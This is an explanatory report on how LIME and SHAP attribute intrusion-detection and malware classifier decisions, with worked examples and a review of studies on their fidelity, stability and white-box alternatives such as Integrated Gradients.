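# Can LIME and SHAP be trusted to explain security classifiers, and what do white-box alternatives offer?

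## What security classifiers do, and what LIME and SHAP compute

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a network or computer and raises an alarm when activity looks like an attack. Many systems compare traffic with signatures, the recorded marks of known attacks, so they miss attacks that nobody has recorded yet. A machine learning classifier trained on labelled examples of normal and hostile traffic can flag hostile traffic even if it matches no signature. Malware classifiers do the same job for files and apps.

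Most of these classifiers are opaque. *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)*, a survey by Neupane, Ables and colleagues (2022), classes nearly all of the state of the art as "black box" models, which give a verdict without the reasons for it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) have become the usual remedies. Both are post-hoc explainers, which analyze a trained model to explain its outputs. They produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its part in a prediction.

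Critics object that the scores can change from one run to the next, that nobody can check them against a known truth, and that they depend on the model's outputs for traffic that could not exist. Some would rather read a network's gradients, while others would extract if-then rules from it or use a detector simple enough to need no explainer. Judging these objections and alternatives requires knowing what goes into a security classifier and what LIME and SHAP compute.

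### One flow, and the people who ask about it

A learned network IDS usually takes as input a flow, a summary record of one connection. The example below is from NSL-KDD, a widely used training set, as reproduced by FKIE-CAD, a German research group that keeps a catalogue of intrusion datasets. Most of the flow's 41 features are left out.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0 | Seconds the connection lasted |
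| Protocol | tcp | Transport protocol |
| Service | bgp | What the connection asked for, here the exchange of routes between routers |
| Flag | S0 | A connection request went out and no reply came |
| Bytes sent / received | 0 / 0 | No data moved |
| Recent connections | 138 | Connections to the same host in the last two seconds |
| SYN error rate | 1.00 | Share of those connections that failed in the same way |
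| Label | neptune | The true answer, which the classifier does not get to see |

A TCP connection opens with a SYN packet, which the other side should acknowledge. In a SYN flood, which this dataset calls "neptune", the attacker sends many SYN packets without completing the connections, until the target has no room left for legitimate ones. The fields above match this pattern well. But the classifier outputs only a number, such as 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, or one such number for each type of attack. If the number passes a threshold, an alarm goes off.

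Malware classifiers differ mainly in their input. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt three. One classifies Android apps using thousands of features describing the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Another classifies PDF files using 135 properties, such as the number of fonts. The third reads an app's raw bytecode, which can amount to more than 500,000 features for a single app. With that many features, an explainer that scores every one is of little use unless nearly all the scores are close to zero.

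Three kinds of people want a reason for an alarm, for different purposes. The analyst in a security operations centre has to decide whether to escalate the alarm, block an address, keep evidence for later, or dismiss the alarm. A score of 0.9 does not help with that choice, but a reason such as "unanswered SYN packets" does, because it points to a known attack and a known defence.

The developer wants to know whether the model has learned something about attacks or only an accident of its training data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives an example from outside security. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME revealed a flaw that the accuracy figure had not. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers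 and have nothing to do with religion.

An auditor, such as a regulator, a customer or a court, may be able to send inputs to a detector and see its outputs without having access to its weights. Warnecke and colleagues name remote auditing as the natural use for explainers that need no access to a model's internals. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) add in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security, that courts do not accept a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it bears on the case. They also list attackers among the readers of explanations, because an attacker can learn from an explanation which features to change next time.

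Four public datasets recur in almost all of the experiments on network traffic:

- **NSL-KDD** is a 2009 revision of the KDD Cup 1999 data, which in turn came from a simulated military network of 1998. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity describes how the revision removed masses of duplicate records, and concedes that the result may not represent real networks well. FKIE-CAD would use it "with reservations, if at all".
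- **UNSW-NB15** has 2,540,044 records with nine types of attack and 49 features, the class label among them. Researchers at UNSW Canberra generated the traffic in a laboratory.
- **CIC-IDS-2017** covers five days of July 2017 on a small test network, with more than 80 features for each flow, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*.
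- **CSE-CIC-IDS2018** is its larger successor, with about 450 victim machines. The entry for it in the German catalogue, FKIE-CAD's *cse cic ids2018*, warns of errors that researchers have found in how its makers ran the attacks, computed the features and labelled the flows.

### LIME, step by step

LIME treats the detector as a sealed box that answers questions. It asks about many altered versions of one input and then fits a simple model to the answers. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, the steps are these:

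1. Describe the input by a row of switches, one for each readable part. A switch is on (1) where an altered version keeps that part and off (0) where it drops it.
2. Make altered versions. LIME draws at random how many switches stay on, and then which ones.
3. Translate each altered version back into the detector's input format, and record the detector's score for it.
4. Weight each version by its closeness to the original, so that small changes count for more than large ones.
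5. Fit a sparse linear model to the weighted scores. LIME first picks a fixed number K of features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then computes their coefficients by least squares.

The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

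Here $x$ is the original input, $z$ is an altered version, and $z'$ is that version's switches. The detector is $f$, and $g$ is the linear model that approximates it, drawn from a class $G$ of readable models. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as the distance $D$ between the original and the altered version grows, and the width $\sigma$ sets how fast. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, limits the explanation to K features by becoming infinite if $g$ uses more.

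The fitted $g$ is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates another one. It is local because it only has to imitate the detector near one input, whereas a global surrogate would have to imitate it everywhere.

The user chooses the number of altered versions, the distance measure, the width $\sigma$, and what it means to turn a feature "off". Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME with 5,000 altered versions, which took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees. Warnecke and colleagues used 500. A word can be deleted from a text, but a network flow always has a duration, so the explainer has to put some value in that field. Warnecke and colleagues describe both LIME and SHAP as setting entries to zero.

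The replacement values may not fit the rest of the record. One of the sample flows that FKIE-CAD gives from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is a DNS lookup over UDP on port 53. All its TCP flag counts are zero because UDP has no such flags. Changing only the protocol field of a TCP flow to "UDP" produces a UDP flow with SYN flags. This is not a valid input, meaning one that obeys the rules of its domain. The detector still scores it, and the explainer includes that score in its fit.

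Another limit, which Ribeiro and colleagues point out, is that if the detector is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that approximates it faithfully. The two-sign detector below is a small example.

### Shapley values, and two ways to get them

SHAP starts from a question in game theory. Several players work together and earn a payout; how much of it does each deserve? In SHAP the players are the features and the payout is the model's score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over the answer that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had given in 1953. With $N$ for the set of all $M$ features, and $v(S)$ for the model's score when only the features in the set $S$ are known, feature $i$ receives

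$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the change in the score from adding feature $i$ to the features already in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score from adding $i$, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

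The appeal of the formula lies in a proof of uniqueness. Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and they ask for three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The scores, together with a base value for the case where no feature is known, add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature contributes more than before, or the same, whatever else is present, then its score does not fall.

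Only Shapley values have all three. LIME's usual weights do not lead to them, so LIME breaks local accuracy, consistency or both.

Popular measures of feature importance fail the consistency requirement. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) took a small decision tree that predicts illness from fever and cough together, and changed it so that cough counted for more. Two standard importance measures for trees, the reduction in error at each split and the number of splits, then ranked cough below fever.

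The proof establishes a unique set of scores only once $v(S)$ is defined. Defining it requires a choice, because a model trained on 41 features cannot run on five, so something must replace the missing ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this choice as often the most consequential in the method. An interventional value function fills in the missing features with values from reference data, whether or not they fit the known features, while a conditional one averages only over cases that fit. The two functions give the same values only if the features are independent.

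Features of network traffic are far from independent. Suppose we know only the S0 flag of the flow in the table. In real traffic that flag often appears during SYN floods, so a conditional average would mostly cover cases with a high SYN error rate and a high attack score. An interventional average would combine the flag with error rates from ordinary traffic, and might well be low. The two definitions then give the flag different credit, although both produce valid Shapley values.

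There remains the cost. With 41 features there are $2^{41}$ subsets, or coalitions, which is about 2.2 trillion. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP deals with this by sampling. It works much as LIME does: alter the input, query the model, fit a weighted linear model. The difference is in the weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit yields Shapley values if a coalition with $s$ of the $M$ features gets the weight

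$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

and if no penalty term applies. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, which forces the fit through those two points and so makes the scores add up. In practice KernelSHAP queries only a sample of the coalitions, and fills in absent features as if all features were independent. Its answer is therefore an estimate that depends on the draw. LIME and KernelSHAP are both sampling-based explainers: all they see of a model is its answers to altered inputs.

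TreeSHAP, from a 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, works only on decision trees and sums of trees, such as random forests, and it does not sample coalitions. For a given coalition, the flow moves down each tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches its value. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches, each weighted by the share of training examples that went that way. Doing this separately for every coalition would take time that grows as $TL2^M$, for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and $M$ features. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once, tracking at every branch what share of the coalitions of each size would reach it. Its time grows only as $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the trees. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features takes 0.08 seconds.

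So TreeSHAP gives the same scores every time for the same model and settings. The procedure just described is the original, path-dependent variant, which approximates conditional values, though imperfectly according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). A later variant computes interventional values using a background dataset, and by 2023 it had become the software's default. Two teams can therefore run TreeSHAP on the same alarm and report different scores because their settings differ.

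### A detector that needs two signs

To see what the scores mean, suppose a detector checks a flow for two signs, unanswered SYN packets and a rare destination port. Either sign alone increases the detector's score only a little, but both together increase it a lot. The detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.5.

| Signs present | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Unanswered SYN only | 0.3 |
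| Rare port only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

A flow arrives with both signs and sets off the alarm. For the Shapley values there are just two orders of arrival. If the SYN sign comes first, it moves the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2. If it comes second, it moves the score from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. The average is

$$\phi_{\text{SYN}}=\tfrac12(0.2+0.7)=0.45,\qquad \phi_{\text{port}}=\tfrac12(0.1+0.6)=0.35$$

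The two scores add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9, as local accuracy requires. KernelSHAP computes the same scores in a different way. Its infinite weights fix the base value at 0.1 and the sum of the scores at 0.8, and it then minimises $(0.2-\phi_{\text{SYN}})^2+(0.1-\phi_{\text{port}})^2$ subject to that sum.

Now the linear fit in the manner of LIME. With two switches there are only four versions of the flow, so one can query them all and no sampling error arises. Give the original flow a weight of 1, each version with one sign a weight of 0.5, and the version with neither a weight of 0.25. The surrogate is $g=b+w_1z_1+w_2z_2$, where $z_1$ is the switch for the SYN sign and $z_2$ the switch for the port. The task is to minimise

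$$(0.9-b-w_1-w_2)^2+0.5\,(0.3-b-w_1)^2+0.5\,(0.2-b-w_2)^2+0.25\,(0.1-b)^2$$

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives three equations:

$$\begin{aligned}2.25\,b+1.5\,w_1+1.5\,w_2&=1.175\\ 1.5\,b+1.5\,w_1+w_2&=1.05\\ 1.5\,b+w_1+1.5\,w_2&=1.00\end{aligned}$$

The solution is $w_1=0.53$, $w_2=0.43$ and $b=-0.12$. The surrogate's weighted squared error is 0.028, and the weighted spread of the detector's scores around their mean is 0.264. The weighted R-squared is therefore $1 - 0.028/0.264 = 0.89$, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

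With a narrower neighbourhood, where the weights are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, the same steps give coefficients of 0.65 and 0.55, and R-squared rises to 0.97. As the neighbourhood narrows further, the coefficients approach 0.7 and 0.6, which is how far the score drops when one removes a single sign from the flow. If the neighbourhood widens until all four versions count equally, the coefficients become 0.45 and 0.35, which for two features are the Shapley values again. All these pairs are valid, but they measure different things, from the effect of removing a sign from this flow to the sign's fair share of the whole rise in the score. An analyst who sees two bars on a screen is unlikely to know which the software has calculated.

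A reader can't tell from any of these pairs of scores that the alarm needs both signs. Imagine a second detector that scores 0.1 with neither sign, 0.55 with unanswered SYN packets only, 0.45 with a rare port only, and 0.9 with both. Its Shapley values for the same flow are also 0.45 and 0.35, but it raises the alarm for unanswered SYN packets on any port, while the first detector does so only if the port is rare. This difference matters to an analyst writing a firewall rule or a developer looking for the source of false alarms.

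Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that attributions have to divide the effect of an interaction among the features. They also showed 34 participants a decision tree in which risk was high only when fever and cough occurred together, and asked them to divide the 60 points of extra risk between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an even split, which is also what Shapley values give.

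The same paper offers SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's effect on its own from its joint effect with another feature. The list of single scores that usually accompanies an alarm cannot show this distinction. For the first detector, the values are 0.20 for the SYN sign alone, 0.10 for the port alone and 0.50 for the pair. For the second detector the joint value is zero, so interaction values distinguish the two detectors. They take longer to compute and make the explanation longer, since 41 features make 820 pairs, and they do not show interactions among three or more features.

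### Local, global, faithful, stable

LIME and SHAP give local explanations, which each cover one prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. People often average local scores to build a global picture, and it is also common to average over a smaller group of predictions. Neupane and colleagues describe an early use of SHAP in intrusion detection in which researchers averaged the scores of 100 flows from one attack. For the neptune attack, the top four features were all related to denial of service and SYN floods. Such an average can hide flows that the model classified using quite different features. Ribeiro and colleagues warn more generally that a feature can be very important overall but irrelevant to a particular prediction, or the reverse.

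Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, whether or not the model is right. If a detector flags flows because of a quirk of the laboratory where its training data came from, a faithful explanation attributes the flags to that quirk. An explanation that attributed them to SYN packets instead would be false, but an analyst would find it more plausible, so plausibility is poor evidence of fidelity.

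The weighted R-squared in the toy example is one measure of fidelity, and its value depends heavily on how the flows are weighted. The narrow fit scored 0.97 because the flow with both signs had nearly all the weight. For a flow with neither sign, the same surrogate predicts −0.31, a score the detector could never give. Researchers have proposed other measures, such as the drop in the model's score when the features an explanation ranks highest are deleted.

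Stability is how far an explanation stays the same when one computes it again for the same input and the same model. Warnecke and colleagues measure it by overlap. They run the explainer twice, take the $k$ highest-ranked features from each run, and compute

$$IS=\frac{|T_1\cap T_2|}{k}$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets. Identical sets give 1 and sets with nothing in common give 0. They typically set $k$ at 10, on the ground that an expert will look at about that many features.

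Neither property guarantees the other. An explainer that returned the same ten features for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. An explainer with little bias but a small sample might be about right on average and still give different results from run to run, which is a problem for an analyst who runs it only once.

### Three things called "white-box"

Those who distrust LIME and SHAP often recommend something "white-box" in their place, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

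Warnecke and colleagues use "white-box" to describe the explainer's access to the model. A white-box explainer has access to all the parameters of a neural network and computes its scores from them, while a black-box explainer such as LIME does not. Neither makes the network itself any simpler. This report calls the white-box approach white-box attribution. Its best-known forms are Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual input, and LRP passes the output score backwards through the layers.

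Nadeem and colleagues use "white-box" to describe the model. A linear regression or a small decision tree is white-box because a person can follow how it produces its output without an explainer. Ables, Kirby and colleagues (2023) use the word in the same sense for their own IDS in *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems Using Competitive Learning Techniques*. Such a model is a transparent detector. The boundary between white-box and black-box models is debatable. Nadeem and colleagues count random forests as black boxes although they consist of trees, and they list clustering methods under both headings.

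The third candidate, rule extraction, derives if-then rules that imitate a trained network. The rules are as readable as a transparent detector, but the network still makes the decisions. The rules are a surrogate, usually a global one, and can misrepresent the network just as LIME's linear model can.

For the two-sign detector, Integrated Gradients and its relatives would still divide the rise of 0.8 between the SYN packets and the port, however exactly they use the weights, because they report one number per feature. An extracted rule, "if unanswered SYN and rare port, then alarm", does capture the combination, but someone has to check that the network behaves that way. If the rule is itself the detector, that check is unnecessary, but someone still has to check whether so simple a detector catches enough attacks and whether people can read it. Nadeem and colleagues found studies that had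 replaced feature names with integers, which turns even a decision tree back into a black box.

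## The case for keeping LIME and SHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP need only a way to send inputs to a model and read its scores. Most alternatives require more. Computing gradients requires the network's weights, and a transparent detector has to replace the one an organization already runs.

### One explainer for any model

Both tools work with any machine learning model, according to *I Choose You*, by Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025). An organization that replaces its random forest with a neural network can keep the same explainer, and its analysts can keep reading the same kind of chart.

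This matters most to outside auditors, including a vendor's customers. The vendor could supply its own explanations, but it has an interest in making the detector look good. Nadeem and colleagues warn of "fairwashing", in which a company uses explanations to make an unfair model appear fair. A customer who can query the detector can run LIME instead of relying on the vendor's explanations.

Using LIME or SHAP on a commercial product has practical obstacles. The product may accept packets rather than rows of flow features, so someone would have to turn each altered row back into traffic. It may also return only "alarm" or "no alarm", which gives LIME's linear model much less to fit than a score would. A dishonest vendor could cheat, since El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, note from earlier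 work that models can recognize the altered inputs LIME and SHAP send and fool the explainer. The IDS studies described below do not test any of this, because the researchers trained the models they explained.

*Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability* (2021), which used SHAP to identify which network features matter for detection, cites SHAP's strong theoretical foundation as an advantage over other methods. This benefit is real but limited, because the axioms behind Shapley values don't specify what replaces a missing feature.

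For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP eliminates the run-to-run variation in scores that critics complain about. Tree ensembles include random forests and XGBoost, both common choices for flow data. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it.

Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0*, claim that transparent models "perform very poorly on high-dimensional data". If so, the only way to get both accuracy and reasons is to use an opaque model with an explainer such as LIME or SHAP. But their list of transparent models includes random forests, which often do well on flow data and which most people would not call readable.

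### What IDS researchers have done with them

In *L-XAIDS*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree, a neural network and an XGBoost model on UNSW-NB15. The tree classified 85% of test flows correctly, the network about 90%, and XGBoost close to that. They used LIME rather than SHAP to explain single flows because SHAP takes longer to run. A LIME explanation took 2.3 seconds on average. To estimate each feature's overall importance, they shuffled its values and measured how much accuracy fell.

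The feature with the most weight was `sttl`, the time-to-live value of packets from the source. It ranked first globally and in all three flows explained with LIME. Time to live limits how many routers a packet may pass through, and the sender's operating system sets the starting value, so it reveals more about the machine than about its user's intentions. In a laboratory dataset, a developer should ask whether the attacking machines simply had different settings. An analysis of the models' errors also pointed to `sttl`, as the models were more likely to miss attacks whose time-to-live values resembled those of normal traffic.

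One of the three explanations is harder to interpret. XGBoost wrongly classed an attack flow as normal, with a probability of 0.66, while LIME's weights for that flow totalled 0.88 towards attack and 0.11 towards normal. Muhammad and colleagues present this as a case where the explanation helps to catch a missed attack, but LIME is supposed to explain the model's answer, not correct it. The surrogate's prediction is its intercept plus its weights, and these weights come to a net 0.77 towards attack. To match the model's attack probability of 0.34, the intercept would have to be about −0.43. Otherwise, the surrogate fitted the model badly at this flow. *L-XAIDS* gives neither the intercept nor the R-squared, so a reader cannot tell which it was. It names local fidelity, consistency and user studies as measures of explanation quality but reports no figures for them.

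An earlier study shows that SHAP can reveal an odd result without explaining it. Mane and Rao (2021), in *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework*, trained a neural network on NSL-KDD and plotted its SHAP values. A high share of connections to the same service raised the predicted probability of an attack, while a high SYN error rate over a host's recent connections lowered it. The second result is odd because a high SYN error rate is a typical sign of a SYN flood. The network may have learned a strange pattern, SHAP may have divided the credit among several correlated error rates in a misleading way, or the plot may show the score for "normal" rather than for "attack". A developer would have to look beyond the plot to find out which.

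*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that produces a SHAP chart for every prediction, in enough detail for an analyst to include it in a forensic report. The paper cautions that SHAP values measure a statistical relationship between features and predictions and cannot prove malicious intent on their own.

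### A flaw that SHAP brought to light

There is better evidence that these tools help developers debug models. Nadeem and colleagues worked through an example using CTU-13, a dataset of network flows from ordinary traffic and from virtual machines infected with real malware. They trained a gradient boosting model, which also sums the outputs of small decision trees, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. They then explained its predictions for 140 flows: 50 correct alarms, 50 correct dismissals, 20 false alarms and 20 missed attacks.

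The SHAP summary showed that the model relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the start time. Start time is a clock reading, so every future flow will have a higher value than any in the training data. The source port is usually an arbitrary number that the sender's operating system picks. A model that depends on these two features has partly memorized when and how the researchers made their recordings, and its accuracy figure did not reveal this.

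Nadeem and colleagues also trained a decision tree with only nine nodes on the same data. It reached 83.6%, less than three points below the opaque model. The tree also split on start time and source port, which supports what SHAP showed. SHAP still adds evidence because it was applied to the boosting model itself. A developer might have found the flaw sooner by reading the tree alone, but that would not prove that the boosting model shares it.

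A developer looking for gross errors across 140 flows can also tolerate some noise in each explanation, unlike an analyst triaging a single alarm.

### Repairs to LIME

The simplest repair is to query the model more times for each explanation. The random error in LIME's coefficients shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of altered versions, so halving it takes four times as many queries. At the speed that Muhammad and colleagues report, an explanation would then take about nine seconds instead of 2.3. More queries reduce only this random error, though, and do not help where no linear model fits the detector well.

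Other repairs change how LIME draws its samples. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, summarize several:

- **S-LIME** keeps adding altered versions until a statistical test indicates that the explanation has settled. The price is more computation.
- **DLIME** replaces random draws with the nearest cluster of training examples, so it gives much more consistent answers. A small cluster can make the fit less accurate.
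- **GLIME** draws its samples close to the input in the first place, where LIME draws widely and then gives distant samples little weight.
- **CA-LIME** uses known causal relationships among the features to generate only realistic samples.

Their own study tested changing the surrogate and the distribution of the altered values together, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They trained four classifiers on 32 features: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and k-nearest neighbours, which labels a flow by the most similar training flows. As surrogates they compared ridge regression, LIME's usual linear model, with a decision tree and a random forest. They drew the altered values from a Gaussian (bell-curve), Beta, Gamma, Pareto or Weibull distribution. They repeated each explanation 30 times, with 5,000 altered versions each time.

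| Surrogate | Fidelity (R-squared) |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | About 1.000 for all four classifiers with Beta, Gamma and Gaussian sampling |
| Random forest | Often above 0.90; about 0.85 for the decision tree and XGBoost with Gaussian sampling |
| Ridge regression | Sometimes below 0.20; 0.047 for XGBoost with Gaussian sampling |

In the last row, which used LIME's default settings, the linear surrogate accounted for less than 5% of the variation in XGBoost's scores, so its coefficients were almost useless for explaining the model. *L-XAIDS* also applied LIME to XGBoost, on other data, but did not report a fidelity figure, which would have shown whether it had the same problem.

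To measure stability, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene listed the top ten features from each of several repeated runs, then divided the number of features two lists share by the number that appear on either. The best result they report is 0.9901, for k-nearest neighbours with a tree surrogate and Pareto sampling. A tree surrogate with Gaussian sampling reached only 0.7095 for the decision tree classifier, meaning two lists shared about eight features out of ten. Pareto and Beta sampling usually gave the most consistent lists. The proposed reason is that these distributions resemble the real data more closely.

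The tree surrogate's near-perfect fidelity is somewhat suspect because it may partly reflect memorization. A regression tree that can grow without limit can give each of the 5,000 altered flows its own leaf and reproduce every score exactly, without learning anything about other flows. The study defines fidelity on the altered flows and does not mention a held-out set. A forest usually predicts unseen cases better than a single tree, yet here the single tree scored higher, as memorization would lead one to expect. The Gaussian results are also consistent with memorization, since the tree surrogate had an R-squared of about 1.000 even though its feature list changed between runs. The experiment also explained only three flows, one each from the most common, second most common and rarest classes. Its results are good evidence against ridge regression with Gaussian sampling, but weaker evidence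 for any particular replacement.

### What is left to read

LIME's appeal was that a person could read its surrogate. A small tree is also readable and can show more about the detector. For the two-sign detector, a tree with four leaves reproduces every score and shows that the alarm requires both signs, which LIME's coefficients did not show. But a tree with thousands of leaves is no easier to read than the detector.

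A random forest surrogate loses most of the readability. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene suggest interpreting it through its feature importances or individual trees, but acknowledge that its complexity may make it harder to interpret. The usual importance scores for a forest have no sign, so they show that a feature mattered but not whether it pointed towards an attack. Running TreeSHAP on the surrogate could recover the direction, but it would explain the surrogate rather than the detector. If the detector is a tree ensemble and its trees are available, it makes more sense to run TreeSHAP on the detector. A forest surrogate is worth considering only for a detector that can be queried but not inspected, and even then it provides little more than a ranked list of features.

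### Repairs for impossible traffic and correlated features

Under all five distributions, LIME can still query the detector with a UDP flow that has TCP flags. El-Mahmoud and colleagues address this with a variant called PA-LIME, which picks a protocol, draws the discrete features from values in the training data, alters the continuous ones, and then corrects the result until it passes a set of rules. For example, a UDP flow loses its TCP flags, and an average must lie between the minimum and maximum. They also prove that if two models agree on every valid input, an explainer that queries only valid inputs will explain both in the same way, so a detector's behavior on impossible traffic doesn't affect the explanation.

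The repair can make LIME less consistent from run to run. The study compared standard LIME with PA-LIME in 12 combinations of model and dataset. In six of them, standard LIME chose the same top features on every run, while PA-LIME's average overlap was only 0.575. PA-LIME changes both the sampling and the correction step, so the comparison does not show which change is responsible. But PA-LIME was better at locating features that a simulated attack had altered, ranking the right feature first in 15% of cases, against 6% for standard LIME.

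Dietz and colleagues tried changing the detector instead. When two features carry nearly the same information, LIME may credit one and SHAP the other, and both can be right. To reduce such disagreements, they cut the data to ten features before training, using six selection methods, and checked whether the two explainers agreed more often. Agreement improved on synthetic data, but results on three real intrusion datasets were mixed, and agreement sometimes fell. Dropping features can also hurt detection. When the synthetic data contained many informative features, only the models that kept them all stayed accurate.

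### Is the explainer itself a black box?

Anyone can read the published methods and code for LIME and SHAP, and can work through the arithmetic by hand for a detector with two features. Neither is possible with a proprietary detector. Ables and colleagues object that LIME and SHAP are themselves black boxes, but this is wrong as a description of the procedures.

The objection is stronger when it concerns a particular output. Suppose LIME gives the SYN sign a weight of 0.53. Confirming that weight would require knowing how the detector really uses the sign, and someone who knew that would not need LIME. An auditor can still rerun the explainer with different random draws or look at the surrogate's R-squared. KernelSHAP's scores always add up to the right total, but the method forces them to, so this is no evidence that the individual scores are correct. For example, scores of 0.7 and 0.1 have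 the same total as 0.45 and 0.35.

For safety-critical uses, Nadeem and colleagues want developers to prove that an explanation is equivalent to the model, and they cite work that did so for some recurrent neural networks. A linear fit around one input cannot meet that standard. They add that such proofs are not yet common in security, so most of the field falls short of the standard, not only LIME and SHAP.

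Public code also does not guarantee that others can reproduce an explanation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), which applied SHAP to two neural network detectors, reports several problems caused by incompatible versions of SHAP and TensorFlow, the software that ran the networks. To keep the computation manageable, it used only 100 samples as SHAP's background data, and a different 100 could give different scores. A forensic report that relies on such an explanation should therefore record the software versions, the explainer's settings, the background data and the random seed.

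## The case for reading the network's own weights and gradients

LIME and KernelSHAP use only a detector's inputs and outputs, but the organization that trained a neural network also has its weights and can compute directly how the score responds to each feature. Estimating that response from random samples adds noise. Warnecke and colleagues point out that predictions and explanations often come from the same system, so the network is available when someone wants an alarm explained.

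Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) took the opposite view in *LEMNA*, arguing that security needs explainers that work without access to a model's internals, because people often use ready-made models without having the full architecture, weights or training data. They also argued that most white-box explainers suit image recognition networks and work poorly on the kinds of network common in security. Whether access is a problem depends on who wants the explanation. Warnecke and colleagues tested how well white-box explainers work on security networks.

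### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest white-box attribution is the gradient, $r_i=\partial F/\partial x_i$, where $F$ is the network's score and $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$. It measures how fast the score changes when the feature changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every feature.

Gradients fail to show a feature's importance where the score has levelled off. Suppose a detector's score rises steadily with the number of unanswered SYN packets, reaches 1 at 100 packets and stays there. For a flow with 200 such packets, adding or removing one doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the packets are the only reason for the alarm.

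Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solves this by also using gradients at other inputs. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and computes

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The factor in front is the difference between the feature's actual value and its baseline value. In the example, the baseline is no packets and the input is 200. The gradient is 0.01 per packet up to 100 packets and zero after that, so the average is 0.005. Multiplying by 200 packets gives 1, which is the whole score.

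IG scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, just as SHAP's add up to the difference between the model's output and its base value. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of $F(x)-F(x')$, and they recommend checking this each time. The check shows whether there were enough points, but not whether the baseline was sensible.

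Integrated gradients also has a theoretical justification. An attribution should depend only on what a network outputs, not on how its layers are arranged, a property called implementation invariance. Two features that play the same role and have the same values should also get the same score. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients, which uses a straight line, always gives such features equal scores.

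Shapley values average over many paths that change one feature at a time, and they can give a different answer from IG. If the score is the smaller of two features, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3, IG gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

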